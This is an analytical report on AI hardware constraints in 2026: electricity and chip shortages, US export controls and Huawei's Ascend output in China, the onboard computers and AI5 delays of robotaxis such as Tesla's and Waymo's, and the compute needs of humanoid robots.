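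Expecting an electricity shortage can also cause a chip shortage. According to CNAS, companies that expect to run out of electricity order fewer chips, so chipmakers see less reason to expand. Suppose a company expects to have 100 megawatts ready in two years and orders 48,000 chips. If 150 megawatts are ready instead, enough for 72,000 chips, the company is short of 24,000 chips that its supplier never planned to make. The electricity shortage of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be one cause of the chip shortage in 2026.

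Conversely, companies that now plan for a chip shortage lasting until 2028 may secure less electricity than they would need if TSMC's new factories opened on time. Neither shortage can be corrected quickly, because a large American data centre takes about two years from approval to running chips, and a new chip factory takes even longer to reach good yields.

### Telling the two apart

Chip rents and sales of new servers are more informative together than separately. An electricity shortage raises the rent for chips that are already running but makes new servers harder to sell, because buyers have nowhere to plug them in.

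| Rent for running chips | New servers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Sold out | Too few chips |
| Rising | Unsold | Too little electricity or too few finished buildings |
| Falling | Unsold | Too little demand at current prices |
| Falling | Sold out | Companies are buying ahead of demand |

Early 2026 fits the first row, since rents were rising and customers had booked new Blackwell capacity months ahead. Late 2026 is harder to classify. The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents, which suggests weak demand. If the B200 rents reported by Silicon Data and EconoTimes are more typical, the unsold servers would suggest that electricity was the limit instead.

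Export controls complicate the comparison. EconoTimes reported that in late November Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold back shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened its rules. Some servers may therefore have gone unsold for lack of permission to ship them, even though a buyer and a building with power were ready.

Companies can also respond to an electricity shortage by ordering fewer chips, which makes the shortage harder to see. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a delayed project may have no idle servers. For such projects, the rent for powered but empty data-centre space is a better guide. If only chips were scarce, that rent should fall as owners waited to fill the space. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that it was rising. Chips were probably the tighter limit at that time, but powered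 space was scarce enough that some chips from a sudden large delivery would have sat unused.

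## China under chip export controls

A lack of electricity is less likely to explain scarce AI computing power in China than in the United States or Europe. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, data and research talent. China is short of chips because the United States has restricted chip sales to it since 2022.

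### What the United States restricts

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration, tightened later | Limits on selling advanced chipmaking tools | Chinese factories remain at about the 7 nm generation |
| October 2022 | Ban on selling chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better | Nvidia sold China weaker versions, such as the H20 |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling HBM that is not already part of a chip | Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks beforehand |
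| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to the H200 | Sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, then a halt |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get one |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The January rule capped sales to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this allowed up to a million chips. Sellers also had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The chips travelled through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them.

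Chinese policy, rather than American policy, was the immediate obstacle to H200 sales in 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its sales of $2.4 billion come to roughly 89,000 chips at the reported price of about $27,000 each. Another 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

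Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. One chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so for an H100

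1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

For the newer B300, the limit is about 220 chips, or three racks. That is enough for a small service but far too little to train a leading model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, because the rule counts the sites together.

The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It took effect too recently to have much affected what Chinese AI companies released in 2026.

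### How much Huawei can make

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output in H100 equivalents is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI worked out Huawei's total from the memory available for each kind of chip. It counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100, and its figures imply about 0.8 of an H100 for the older 910C. The last column follows from these figures.

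| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR, made in China | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide 44 per cent of the computing power, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its smuggling figures are speculative because they are based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory.

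The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships. Without the Chinese HBM in the table, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

Other estimates also put Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. In December 2025, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make a million Ascend chips in 2026 and estimated that it would produce less than 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Doubling the number of chips raised the figure to only 4 or 5 per cent. IFP estimates that a million H200s would be about four times what all of China could make in 2026, which implies Chinese output of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. This is lower than Epoch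 AI's estimate, and part of the difference may be in whether they count chips that use foreign HBM or no HBM at all.

Logic dies are not the main limit on the number of chips. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips under contract, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several exposures with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more dies. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's 3 nm process. Huawei has adapted by making the dies smaller. Each Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C had two of about 665 mm².

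A rough calculation shows how few wafers this takes. Epoch AI illustrates SMIC's yields with a phone chip of 137 mm² of which 70 per cent work. At the same rate of defects, about 35 per cent of 400 mm² dies would work, which leaves 50 good dies on a wafer, enough for 25 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would then need

1,070,000 ÷ 25 ≈ 43,000 wafers.

In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in 2026. Making Huawei's dies would take about three weeks of that capacity. Even if yields were half as good, SMIC could still make more logic dies than Huawei would have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for.

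Prices also suggest that memory is the limit. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, to more than $37,000, and its competitor Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) attributes both increases to the cost of high-bandwidth memory. If the 950DT cost $20,000, as Epoch AI had assumed, Nvidia's B300 would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At $37,000, the B300 offers about 6.3 times as much, although Huawei's price may cover more components than Epoch AI's.

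### Whether Chinese production will catch up

CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, is expected to increase the DRAM wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI separates its effect from that of better chips:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, with 73 times as much memory and 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028 Huawei would have much more memory, which would cut Nvidia's lead in memory to 11 times. But Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, so the overall gap would still be about 100 times. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents that year, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, the figure would be 3.2 per cent.

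Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The chip uses the same SMIC process as the 950, so Huawei has to double its performance mostly by putting more silicon into each package. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, but it does not expect to do so in an Ascend before 2030.

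American Affairs (2026) expects Chinese toolmakers to have a dramatic effect on the industry by the end of the decade, but Epoch AI doubts that Chinese lithography machines will help before 2030. Even in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### How Chinese AI companies adapted

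The AI developer DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. According to McGuire, it did so most recently in a technical paper of December 2025. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI blames the failure on immature software. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, is years behind.

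Chinese chips have done better at inference. DeepSeek delayed its V4 model for months while it rewrote it to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, according to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds the day it was released. DeepSeek now runs its own service on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the resulting demand raised the price of the Ascend 950PR by about 20 per cent, Tom's Hardware reports. The delay came from switching to a different kind of chip as well as from having too few. The possible delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is more directly due to limited access to computing power.

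Huawei designed the two versions of the Ascend 950 around the memory it could get. The 950PR, with its slower memory, is for reading prompts, and the 950DT, which has HBM, is for writing answers. For a model that reads 100 GB of parameters per token, the earlier formula gives a maximum of 16 tokens per second for a single answer on a 950PR, 40 on a 950DT and 80 on a Blackwell chip. Using the 950PR for prompts saves scarce HBM for writing answers, which needs the faster memory.

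Chinese developers also build models that need less arithmetic. V4 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V4 therefore uses only about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token. Developers elsewhere use the same design, so export controls are not the only reason for it, but it suits Huawei's hardware because many weak chips can each hold a few of the parts.

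Huawei's new SuperPoD connects 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper it matches about 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, but uses nearly seven times as many chips. It also needs more electricity and networking equipment for the same work. Data slows down when it crosses the system, and Huawei has not published measurements of the slowdown.

### Chips or money

American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because there are too few chips for them to buy. If they were short of money instead, export controls would matter less than they seem to.

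Chinese companies' orders support McGuire's view. By January 2026, they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion at $27,000 each. Some of these orders were probably inflated, but several of the largest internet companies ended up with only about 10,000 chips each, and a company that could not afford more than that is unlikely to have ordered so many.

Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones partly because they invest less. They spend about a seventh as much, which at the same prices would buy about a seventh of the computing power. At the end of 2025 they owned about a fourteenth of what the five American hyperscalers owned, excluding smuggled and rented chips. This suggests that they get perhaps half as much computing power for their money, though the comparison is crude because it sets one period's spending against chips bought over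 several years. Nobody knows how much more they would spend if they could buy chips freely, so the gap can't be divided precisely between restricted access to chips and lower investment.

Beijing's import policy is a separate cause of China's AI chip shortage. Chinese AI companies could have had the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, without any change in American export controls.

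### The dispute over selling to China

Opponents of sales, including CNAS, argue that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies, because all advanced chips depend on the same factories. IFP examined whether H200s share inputs with newer chips, whether those inputs are scarce, and whether American customers would otherwise get them. It found strong evidence for all three in the case of H200s that Nvidia has not yet made.

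The exchange is also unequal. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same type, so

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s.

Each B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200, so America would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. IFP presents this as an upper limit, since it assumes memory makers cannot produce more HBM. Rubin uses a newer type of HBM, so freeing capacity for it would take longer than moving finished stacks from one product to another.

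The argument is weaker for chips that already exist. In March, IFP found little evidence that American customers wanted Nvidia's stock of H200s, as worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some American companies might well want the H200s in Hong Kong now. At late-November rents for the less capable H100, a $27,000 chip would earn back its price in about a year, not counting servers and electricity.

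Opponents of chip exports also want to preserve America's lead. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales to China would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Actual sales were far too small to do this.

Supporters of chip sales to China reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). DeepSeek V4 is evidence for this view, because DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model so that Huawei could prepare its software. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's software could improve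 faster as more Chinese developers use it and report its faults.

The Trump administration also had reason to allow sales because, according to Tom's Hardware, its officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. If so, refusing to sell would have left the market to a strong competitor. Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 suggests that the officials greatly overestimated Huawei. As long as HBM supply keeps Huawei's output below demand, H200s would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Ascends.

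Chip sales can create dependence only if Beijing allows them. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal to import H20s was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. But Beijing later restricted the H200 too, while Chinese companies were short of computing power, which suggests it is willing to accept a shortage now to build up Chinese chipmakers.

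## Robotaxi fleets

The HBM shortage that holds back Huawei does not directly affect robotaxis, because their onboard computers don't use HBM. Robotaxi companies still compete with cloud companies for logic wafers and ordinary DRAM, and Tesla seems to have partly lost out in 2026.

### What a robotaxi computes on board

The car's computer receives data from cameras, radar and, in most robotaxis, lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It removes noise, combines the data into one picture of the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. It repeats this many times a second with new data. The American company Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, does all of this inside the car within milliseconds, according to its own *A look under our trunk* (2026).

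A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second. If it relied on a data centre that took a tenth of a second to reply, it would travel 1.4 metres before it began to react, which might be tolerable. If its mobile connection failed for two seconds, it would travel 28 metres without instructions.

The sensors also produce too much data to upload. Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras. If each takes ten 8-megapixel pictures a second, with 12 bits per pixel, then

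13 × 8,000,000 × 10 × 12 ≈ 12.5 gigabits per second,

before counting lidar and radar. A mobile network could not carry that reliably for one car, let alone for hundreds in the same city. Compression would reduce the amount but add delay and lose detail.

Working for a single car makes the computer less efficient. A data-centre chip reads a model's parameters once for a whole batch of users, while an onboard chip has to read them again for each decision. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the size of the model:

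largest model = memory bandwidth ÷ decisions per second.

Waymo's custom chip has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, according to ServeTheHome. At 20 decisions a second, it could read at most about 14 GB of parameters per decision. Adding memory would not let it run a model larger than that at the same speed.

Training and simulation stay in data centres. In simulation, developers test new software on recorded or invented traffic situations. SemiAnalysis made the same distinction for Tesla some years ago, between the chips that train its models and the chip that runs them in the car. Neither training nor simulation grows in proportion to the fleet, because a company can copy one trained model into any number of cars. A shortage of accelerators would slow improvements to the software, but existing cars would keep driving. Waymo is well placed even for training, since Google owns about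 a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

Remote assistance depends on a network. When a car cannot handle a blocked street on its own, it can send pictures to a person who suggests what to do. This takes staff and a good connection but little computing power. The car still drives itself, and it must be able to stop safely if no answer comes.

### The computers compared

| Vehicle computer | Main chips | Process | Memory | Number per vehicle |
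|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation | Waymo's sensor chip, plus other processors | 5 nm (sensor chip) | LPDDR5X (sensor chip) | 2 sensor chips, plus others |
| Tesla AI4 | Tesla's own | 5 nm | 16 GB per chip | 2 |
| Tesla AI5 (planned) | Tesla's own | 3 nm at TSMC, 2 nm at Samsung | About 96 GB per chip | Undecided for cars |
| Nvidia Hyperion 10 | Nvidia Thor | 4 nm | LPDDR5X | 2 |
| Pony.ai, seventh generation | Nvidia Orin | 8 nm | LPDDR5 | 4 |

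Waymo's computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other fails. According to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system*, two custom chips provide much of the computer's processing power. They perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, mostly to prepare sensor data for the models that make driving decisions. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* therefore calls the chip a front end and warns against comparing its speed with a complete driving computer's. Nvidia and AMD still supply Waymo with other parts.

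One Tesla AI5 chip has about five times the useful computing power of the two AI4 chips in today's cars combined, according to EVwire. This is consistent with Tesla's figure of about ten times the power of a single AI4.

In October 2025, Nvidia announced Hyperion 10, a ready-made platform for carmakers that do not want to design their own computer. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator, uses four of Nvidia's older Orin chips in each car, which together perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second. Orin is made on an 8 nm process, several generations behind the 3 nm process TSMC uses for Rubin. A company can evidently run driverless taxis without competing for 3 nm wafers, although newer chips let it run larger models or use less electricity.

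### Chips for a million robotaxis a year

Suppose manufacturers build a million robotaxis a year with two AI5-class chips in each. The AI5 die is about half the largest area a lithography machine can print, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*, or roughly 430 mm². By the dies-per-wafer formula used for data-centre chips, a wafer holds 132 of them, and at the same assumed defect rate about 106 work. So

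wafers needed = 2,000,000 ÷ 106 ≈ 19,000.

The result depends on the size of the chip:

| Die | Working dies per wafer | Wafers for two million chips | Share of 2025 advanced logic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's sensor chip, 208 mm² | 264 | 7,600 | 0.2% |
| Tesla AI5, about 430 mm² | 106 | 19,000 | 0.6% |
| As large as an H100's, 800 mm² | 43 | 47,000 | 1.4% |

The first row understates what a Waymo car needs, because it leaves out its other processors. Even if each car also had two dies of 800 mm², a million cars would take about 54,000 wafers, or 1.6 per cent of the supply.

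Memory makes a smaller dent. The SemiAnalysis figures on falling phone sales imply that the world wants about 49 billion GB of DRAM in 2026. A million cars with AI4 computers need

1,000,000 × 2 × 16 GB = 32 million GB,

which is less than 0.1 per cent of that. With AI5s they would need 192 million GB, or 0.4 per cent, about as much as 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubins take up once their share of the Vera processors is included.

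Actual fleets are tiny by comparison. Waymo runs about 4,000 vehicles in 11 American cities. Most are Jaguars that predate the custom chip, but if every vehicle had two of the chips, TSMC could make them all from about 30 wafers. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year, it would take eight years to reach a million vehicles. Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas on 22 September 2026, according to 硅谷101's *让人类交出方向盘* (2026).

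Tesla needs far more chips than its robotaxi fleet alone requires, because it puts the same computer into the cars it sells to the public, of which it delivered about 1.6 million in 2025. SemiAnalysis pointed out that this gives Tesla a much tighter cost limit than Waymo, which can spread the price of a computer over years of fares. Tesla also can't introduce a new chip with only a few thousand units, because the company has said it needs several hundred thousand finished AI5 boards before it can switch its production lines.

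### How AI5 slipped

Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026) lists Musk's successive promises, and later reports continue the story:

| Date | Event | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Musk promises AI5 in cars in the second half of 2025 | Public statement |
| July 2025 | Musk calls the design finished | Public statement |
| November 2025 | Musk moves volume production to 2027 | Public statement |
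| January 2026 | Musk calls the design almost done | Public statement |
| 15 April 2026 | Musk announces the tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory | Public statement |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk says AI5 will go to robots and cars will stay on AI4 | Public statement |
| 27 November 2026 | Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reports that wide use in cars may wait until 2028 | Unnamed supply-chain sources |
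| 2 December 2026 | The Information reports that Tesla has cancelled AI4.5, an interim chip for cars | Two unnamed people; Tesla has not confirmed it |

Most of this delay came from finishing the chip's design late, not from a shortage of wafers. Electrek puts the usual time from tape-out, when the design is finished, to volume production at 12 to 18 months. To have AI5 in cars by the end of 2025, Tesla would have had to reach tape-out between June and December 2024. It did so in April 2026, 16 to 22 months late, and could not have used production wafers before then. The mid-2027 target allows 14 months from tape-out, which is within the usual range.

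Any delay from 2027 to 2028 could instead come from limited chip supply. Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese company, prepares other companies' chip designs for manufacture and orders the wafers from TSMC. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Commercial Times* report that GUC's 3 nm allocation for 2027 is much larger than before but still too small for all its customers, and that GUC is expected to serve Google's and Microsoft's chips first.

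*特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, adds that cloud companies' orders are steadier and more profitable for GUC. It reports that Tesla's AI5 chip does get a small share of GUC's wafers, which will go to the robots before the cars. TSMC owns about 35 per cent of GUC but doesn't give it priority for that reason, and instead allocates wafers according to customers' credit, prepayments and finances.

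Neither Tesla nor GUC has commented, and the two articles may well rely on the same sources. But the claim fits what else is known about 3 nm supply. In July, 快科技's *高通、特斯拉抢着用！台积电3纳米产能满载 订单排到2027年* (2026) already reported that TSMC's 3 nm lines were full, with orders stretching into 2027.

If Tesla needs 300,000 boards with two chips each, the chips would take about 5,700 wafers, less than 0.4 per cent of a year's 3 nm output at TSMC's late-2025 rate. TSMC could easily supply them if it chose to. Tesla's difficulty is its place in the queue, and the late design probably made that worse, because Tesla could hardly commit to wafers years ahead for a chip whose completion date kept changing.

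Samsung could make up some of the shortfall, as it is due to make a 2 nm version of AI5 in Texas. Shilov (2026) reports in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* that this design was ready in July, three months after TSMC's version. Even on the usual schedule, volume production would not begin until some time between July 2027 and January 2028. Samsung has also had trouble with 2 nm yields, which Electrek blames for a six-month delay to AI6, the chip after AI5.

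Power use is another reason to keep AI5 out of cars. EVwire estimates that an AI5 computer draws up to 800 watts under heavy load, against 160 to 200 for AI4. In city traffic at an average of 30 km/h, 800 watts adds about 27 watt-hours per kilometre and 200 watts adds about 7. If the rest of the car uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre, switching from AI4 to AI5 would cut its range by about 11 per cent. Tesla hopes to get closer to 250 watts in some conditions, which would reduce range by only 1 per cent. Until it does, AI5 would not suit an electric car even if more wafers were available.

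### AI4.5 and the price of memory

Tesla's fallback was a modest upgrade to the existing computer. On 22 April 2026 Musk announced a version of AI4 that would have 32 GB of memory per chip instead of 16 and about 10 per cent more computing power and bandwidth, and would enter production from mid-2027, according to 刘 (2026), in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD*. On 22 November he said that Tesla had cut the planned memory to 24 GB because of the price of memory. Ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported the cancellation.

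Electrek reported in April that AI4.5 was already in new Model Ys. Later reports all describe a chip that was not yet in production, so the name has probably referred to two different computers.

The memory shortage accounts for Tesla's decision to cut the chip's memory, but probably not for its decision to cancel the chip. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, says the trouble began when Tesla moved the chip to LPDDR5X to save energy, and the new memory could not deliver data fast enough. Tesla would have had this design problem even if memory were cheap. Musk said Tesla cut the memory because 32 GB was expensive and also hard to use with so little bandwidth. The second reason makes sense because the chip has to read its model again for every decision.

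For cars already in production, the effect of the shortage is a higher cost. Musk said in November that an AI4 computer costs twice as much as before because of memory and storage prices. If Tesla's memory and storage costs have risen as much as phone makers' memory costs, to 4.5 times their old level, and nothing else has changed, then with m as their original share of the cost

1 + 3.5m = 2, so m ≈ 0.29.

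Memory and storage would have risen from 29 per cent of the computer's cost to 64 per cent. If the computer used to cost $1,000, the increase is $1,000 a car, or $1.6 billion a year across Tesla's production.

That is painful for a company that sells cars, but Tesla is still building them. In 2021 carmakers had to park unfinished cars because they could not get chips at any price. The trade associations that asked the US government for help in June 2026 evidently feared a repeat. A smaller carmaker without a long-term memory contract is more exposed than Tesla.

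A robotaxi operator can afford the price much more easily. Waymo's fleet makes about 500,000 paid trips a week, or 18 per car per day. If the average fare is $20, a car takes in $360 a day, so its fares would cover an extra $1,000 for memory in about three days. One wafer yields enough AI5 chips for 53 cars, which would take in about $7 million a year at that rate. An operator with a working service could pay several times the normal price for its chips, if TSMC or a design firm were willing to sell to the highest bidder.

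### Whether AI4 is enough

If Tesla's cars can drive safely without supervision on AI4, the delay to AI5 hardly matters for its robotaxis. Tesla already makes AI4 computers for well over a million cars a year, so 10,000 robotaxis would use little more than two days' production. If AI4 is not good enough, the delay leaves Tesla short of the chip it needs, however few wafers that chip would take.

Asked on 22 November when AI5 would reach new cars, Musk answered that Tesla's AI4 chip can "solve superhuman driving" (Faisal, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*, 2026). At Tesla's annual meeting, he said that the driving software now runs about ten times as efficiently on AI4 as it did at the start of 2025, and that Tesla has not yet found the chip's limit (IT之家, *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用*, 2026). Tesla had planned the launch of the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi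 with no steering wheel or pedals, around AI4, and the car began service in Austin in September.

Tesla's record is a reason to doubt that AI4 will be enough. The company sold cars with the previous computer, AI3, on the promise that they would one day drive themselves. In April 2026 Musk conceded that AI3 could not do this because it has only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. He also has a strong interest in saying that AI4 is sufficient, since millions of customers have bought it and no replacement is ready. Electrek thinks that computing power clearly limits the larger models Tesla would like to run.

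The tenfold gain in efficiency is the better argument, because it lets Tesla run larger models on existing hardware. But the figure comes from Tesla and measures how fast the software runs, not how safely the car drives. A few hundred cars in Texas are also too few to show how often AI4 would fail in rare situations. Pony.ai's use of 8 nm chips suggests that an old manufacturing process is no obstacle in itself, although Pony.ai's cars, unlike Tesla's, have lidar, which makes some of the work easier.

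### Other limits on robotaxi fleets

More chips would not let Waymo put more cars on the road now. Its clearest problem in 2026 was driving near roadworks. The Next Web reports that Waymo recalled its software after cars had entered freeway construction zones 13 times, and that it suspended freeway rides in May before restoring them in July. A faster computer would not necessarily have prevented this, since a car can detect a closure and still respond wrongly.

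According to The Next Web, Waymo's own data show fewer crashes and injuries than with human drivers, but no outside body has audited the data. This gives regulators a reason for caution that a larger supply of chips would not remove.

Suspending freeway rides increases the number of cars Waymo needs. If a trip takes 20 minutes by freeway and 30 on city streets, a car that could make three trips an hour can make only two, and Waymo needs 50% more cars to carry the same number of passengers. Each extra car needs a computer, but at Waymo's present size the chips for them would come from a few wafers.

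Getting the vehicles is harder. Jaguar has stopped making the model that makes up most of Waymo's fleet. The replacement, the Ojai, comes from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, and the US government is tightening its rules on Chinese vehicle hardware. Waymo (2026) designed its sixth-generation system to fit several kinds of vehicle, which gives it some protection if one supplier drops out. Waymo also has to map each new area in detail and build depots for charging and cleaning before it can carry passengers there.

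Tesla, by contrast, has its own car factories and a large supply of AI4 computers, and it relies less on detailed maps, so it could expand quickly if its software were good enough. Notebookcheck expected the Cybercab to have a harder time getting permits than a Model Y, because nobody can take over in a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Texas let the Cybercab start anyway, but Tesla also needs approval in stricter states. Its place in the queue for 3 nm wafers would determine how many robotaxis it can run only if regulators or Tesla's own crash figures show that AI4 falls short.

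## General-purpose robots

General-purpose robots are meant to do many kinds of physical work instead of repeating one task on an assembly line. Many are humanoids, with two arms and two legs, such as Tesla's Optimus. Like robotaxis, they carry an onboard computer with LPDDR instead of HBM, but more of their computing can take place in a data centre. A two-legged robot still needs its onboard computer to keep correcting its balance or it will fall over, whereas a robotaxi that loses its connection can usually brake and wait.

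### Fast control and slow reasoning

A humanoid's software works at several speeds. A small control program adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second to keep the robot upright. A larger model, running perhaps ten times a second, turns camera images into movements such as closing a hand around a cup. The slowest part can take several seconds to interpret a request like "clear the table" and divide it into steps.

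Balance leaves the least time. If a stiff body with its centre of mass h metres above the ground starts to tip and nothing corrects it,

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t ÷ √(h ÷ 9.8)),

where cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With h at one metre, a lean of 1 degree is still about 1 degree after a tenth of a second, but it reaches 2.5 degrees after half a second and 11.5 after a full second. A data centre that always answered within a tenth of a second might just about keep the robot standing. A one-second gap in the mobile connection would probably bring it down.

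A robot can tolerate much longer delays in planning a task than in controlling its movements. A two-second pause before a 30-second task adds 7 per cent to the total time. But if the robot had to wait half a second for a data centre before every one-second movement, it would get a third less done. Movements therefore have to be computed on board, while plans can be computed on board or in a data centre.

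The robot also has to avoid people while it plans. Nvidia says developers can partition the GPU on Jetson Thor, its current robot computer, so that long reasoning tasks take no capacity from more urgent ones. If the plan comes from a data centre, the onboard software still needs a safe way to stop when no answer arrives, such as having the robot put down what it is holding and stand still.

### What a robot computer can run

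Nvidia says Boston Dynamics, 1X, Amazon Robotics and several other robot makers build on Thor. UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker, has used the previous generation, Orin. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the Thor modules and their prices for orders of at least 1,000, from ServerNews' *NVIDIA повысила цены на модули Jetson* (2026). TrendForce's *Musk: Tesla's In-House AI5 Chip to Tape Out, AI6 Development Underway* (2025) gives the speed of Tesla's AI5.

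| Computer | Trillion operations per second | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (watts) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor T5000 | 2,070 | 128 | 273 | 40–130 | $4,999 |
| Thor T4000 | 1,200 | 64 | 273 | 40–70 | $2,999 |
| Thor T3000 (early 2027) | 865 | 32 | 273 | About half the T5000's | – |
| Thor T2000 (early 2027) | 400 | 16 | – | – | – |
| Tesla AI5 (2027) | 2,000–2,500 | 96 | – | – | Not for sale |

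The Thor speeds are for 4-bit numbers, and the T5000's speed assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, the T5000 does 517 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of an H100's speed. TrendForce doesn't give the number format for AI5, so it could be about as fast as the T5000 or several times faster.

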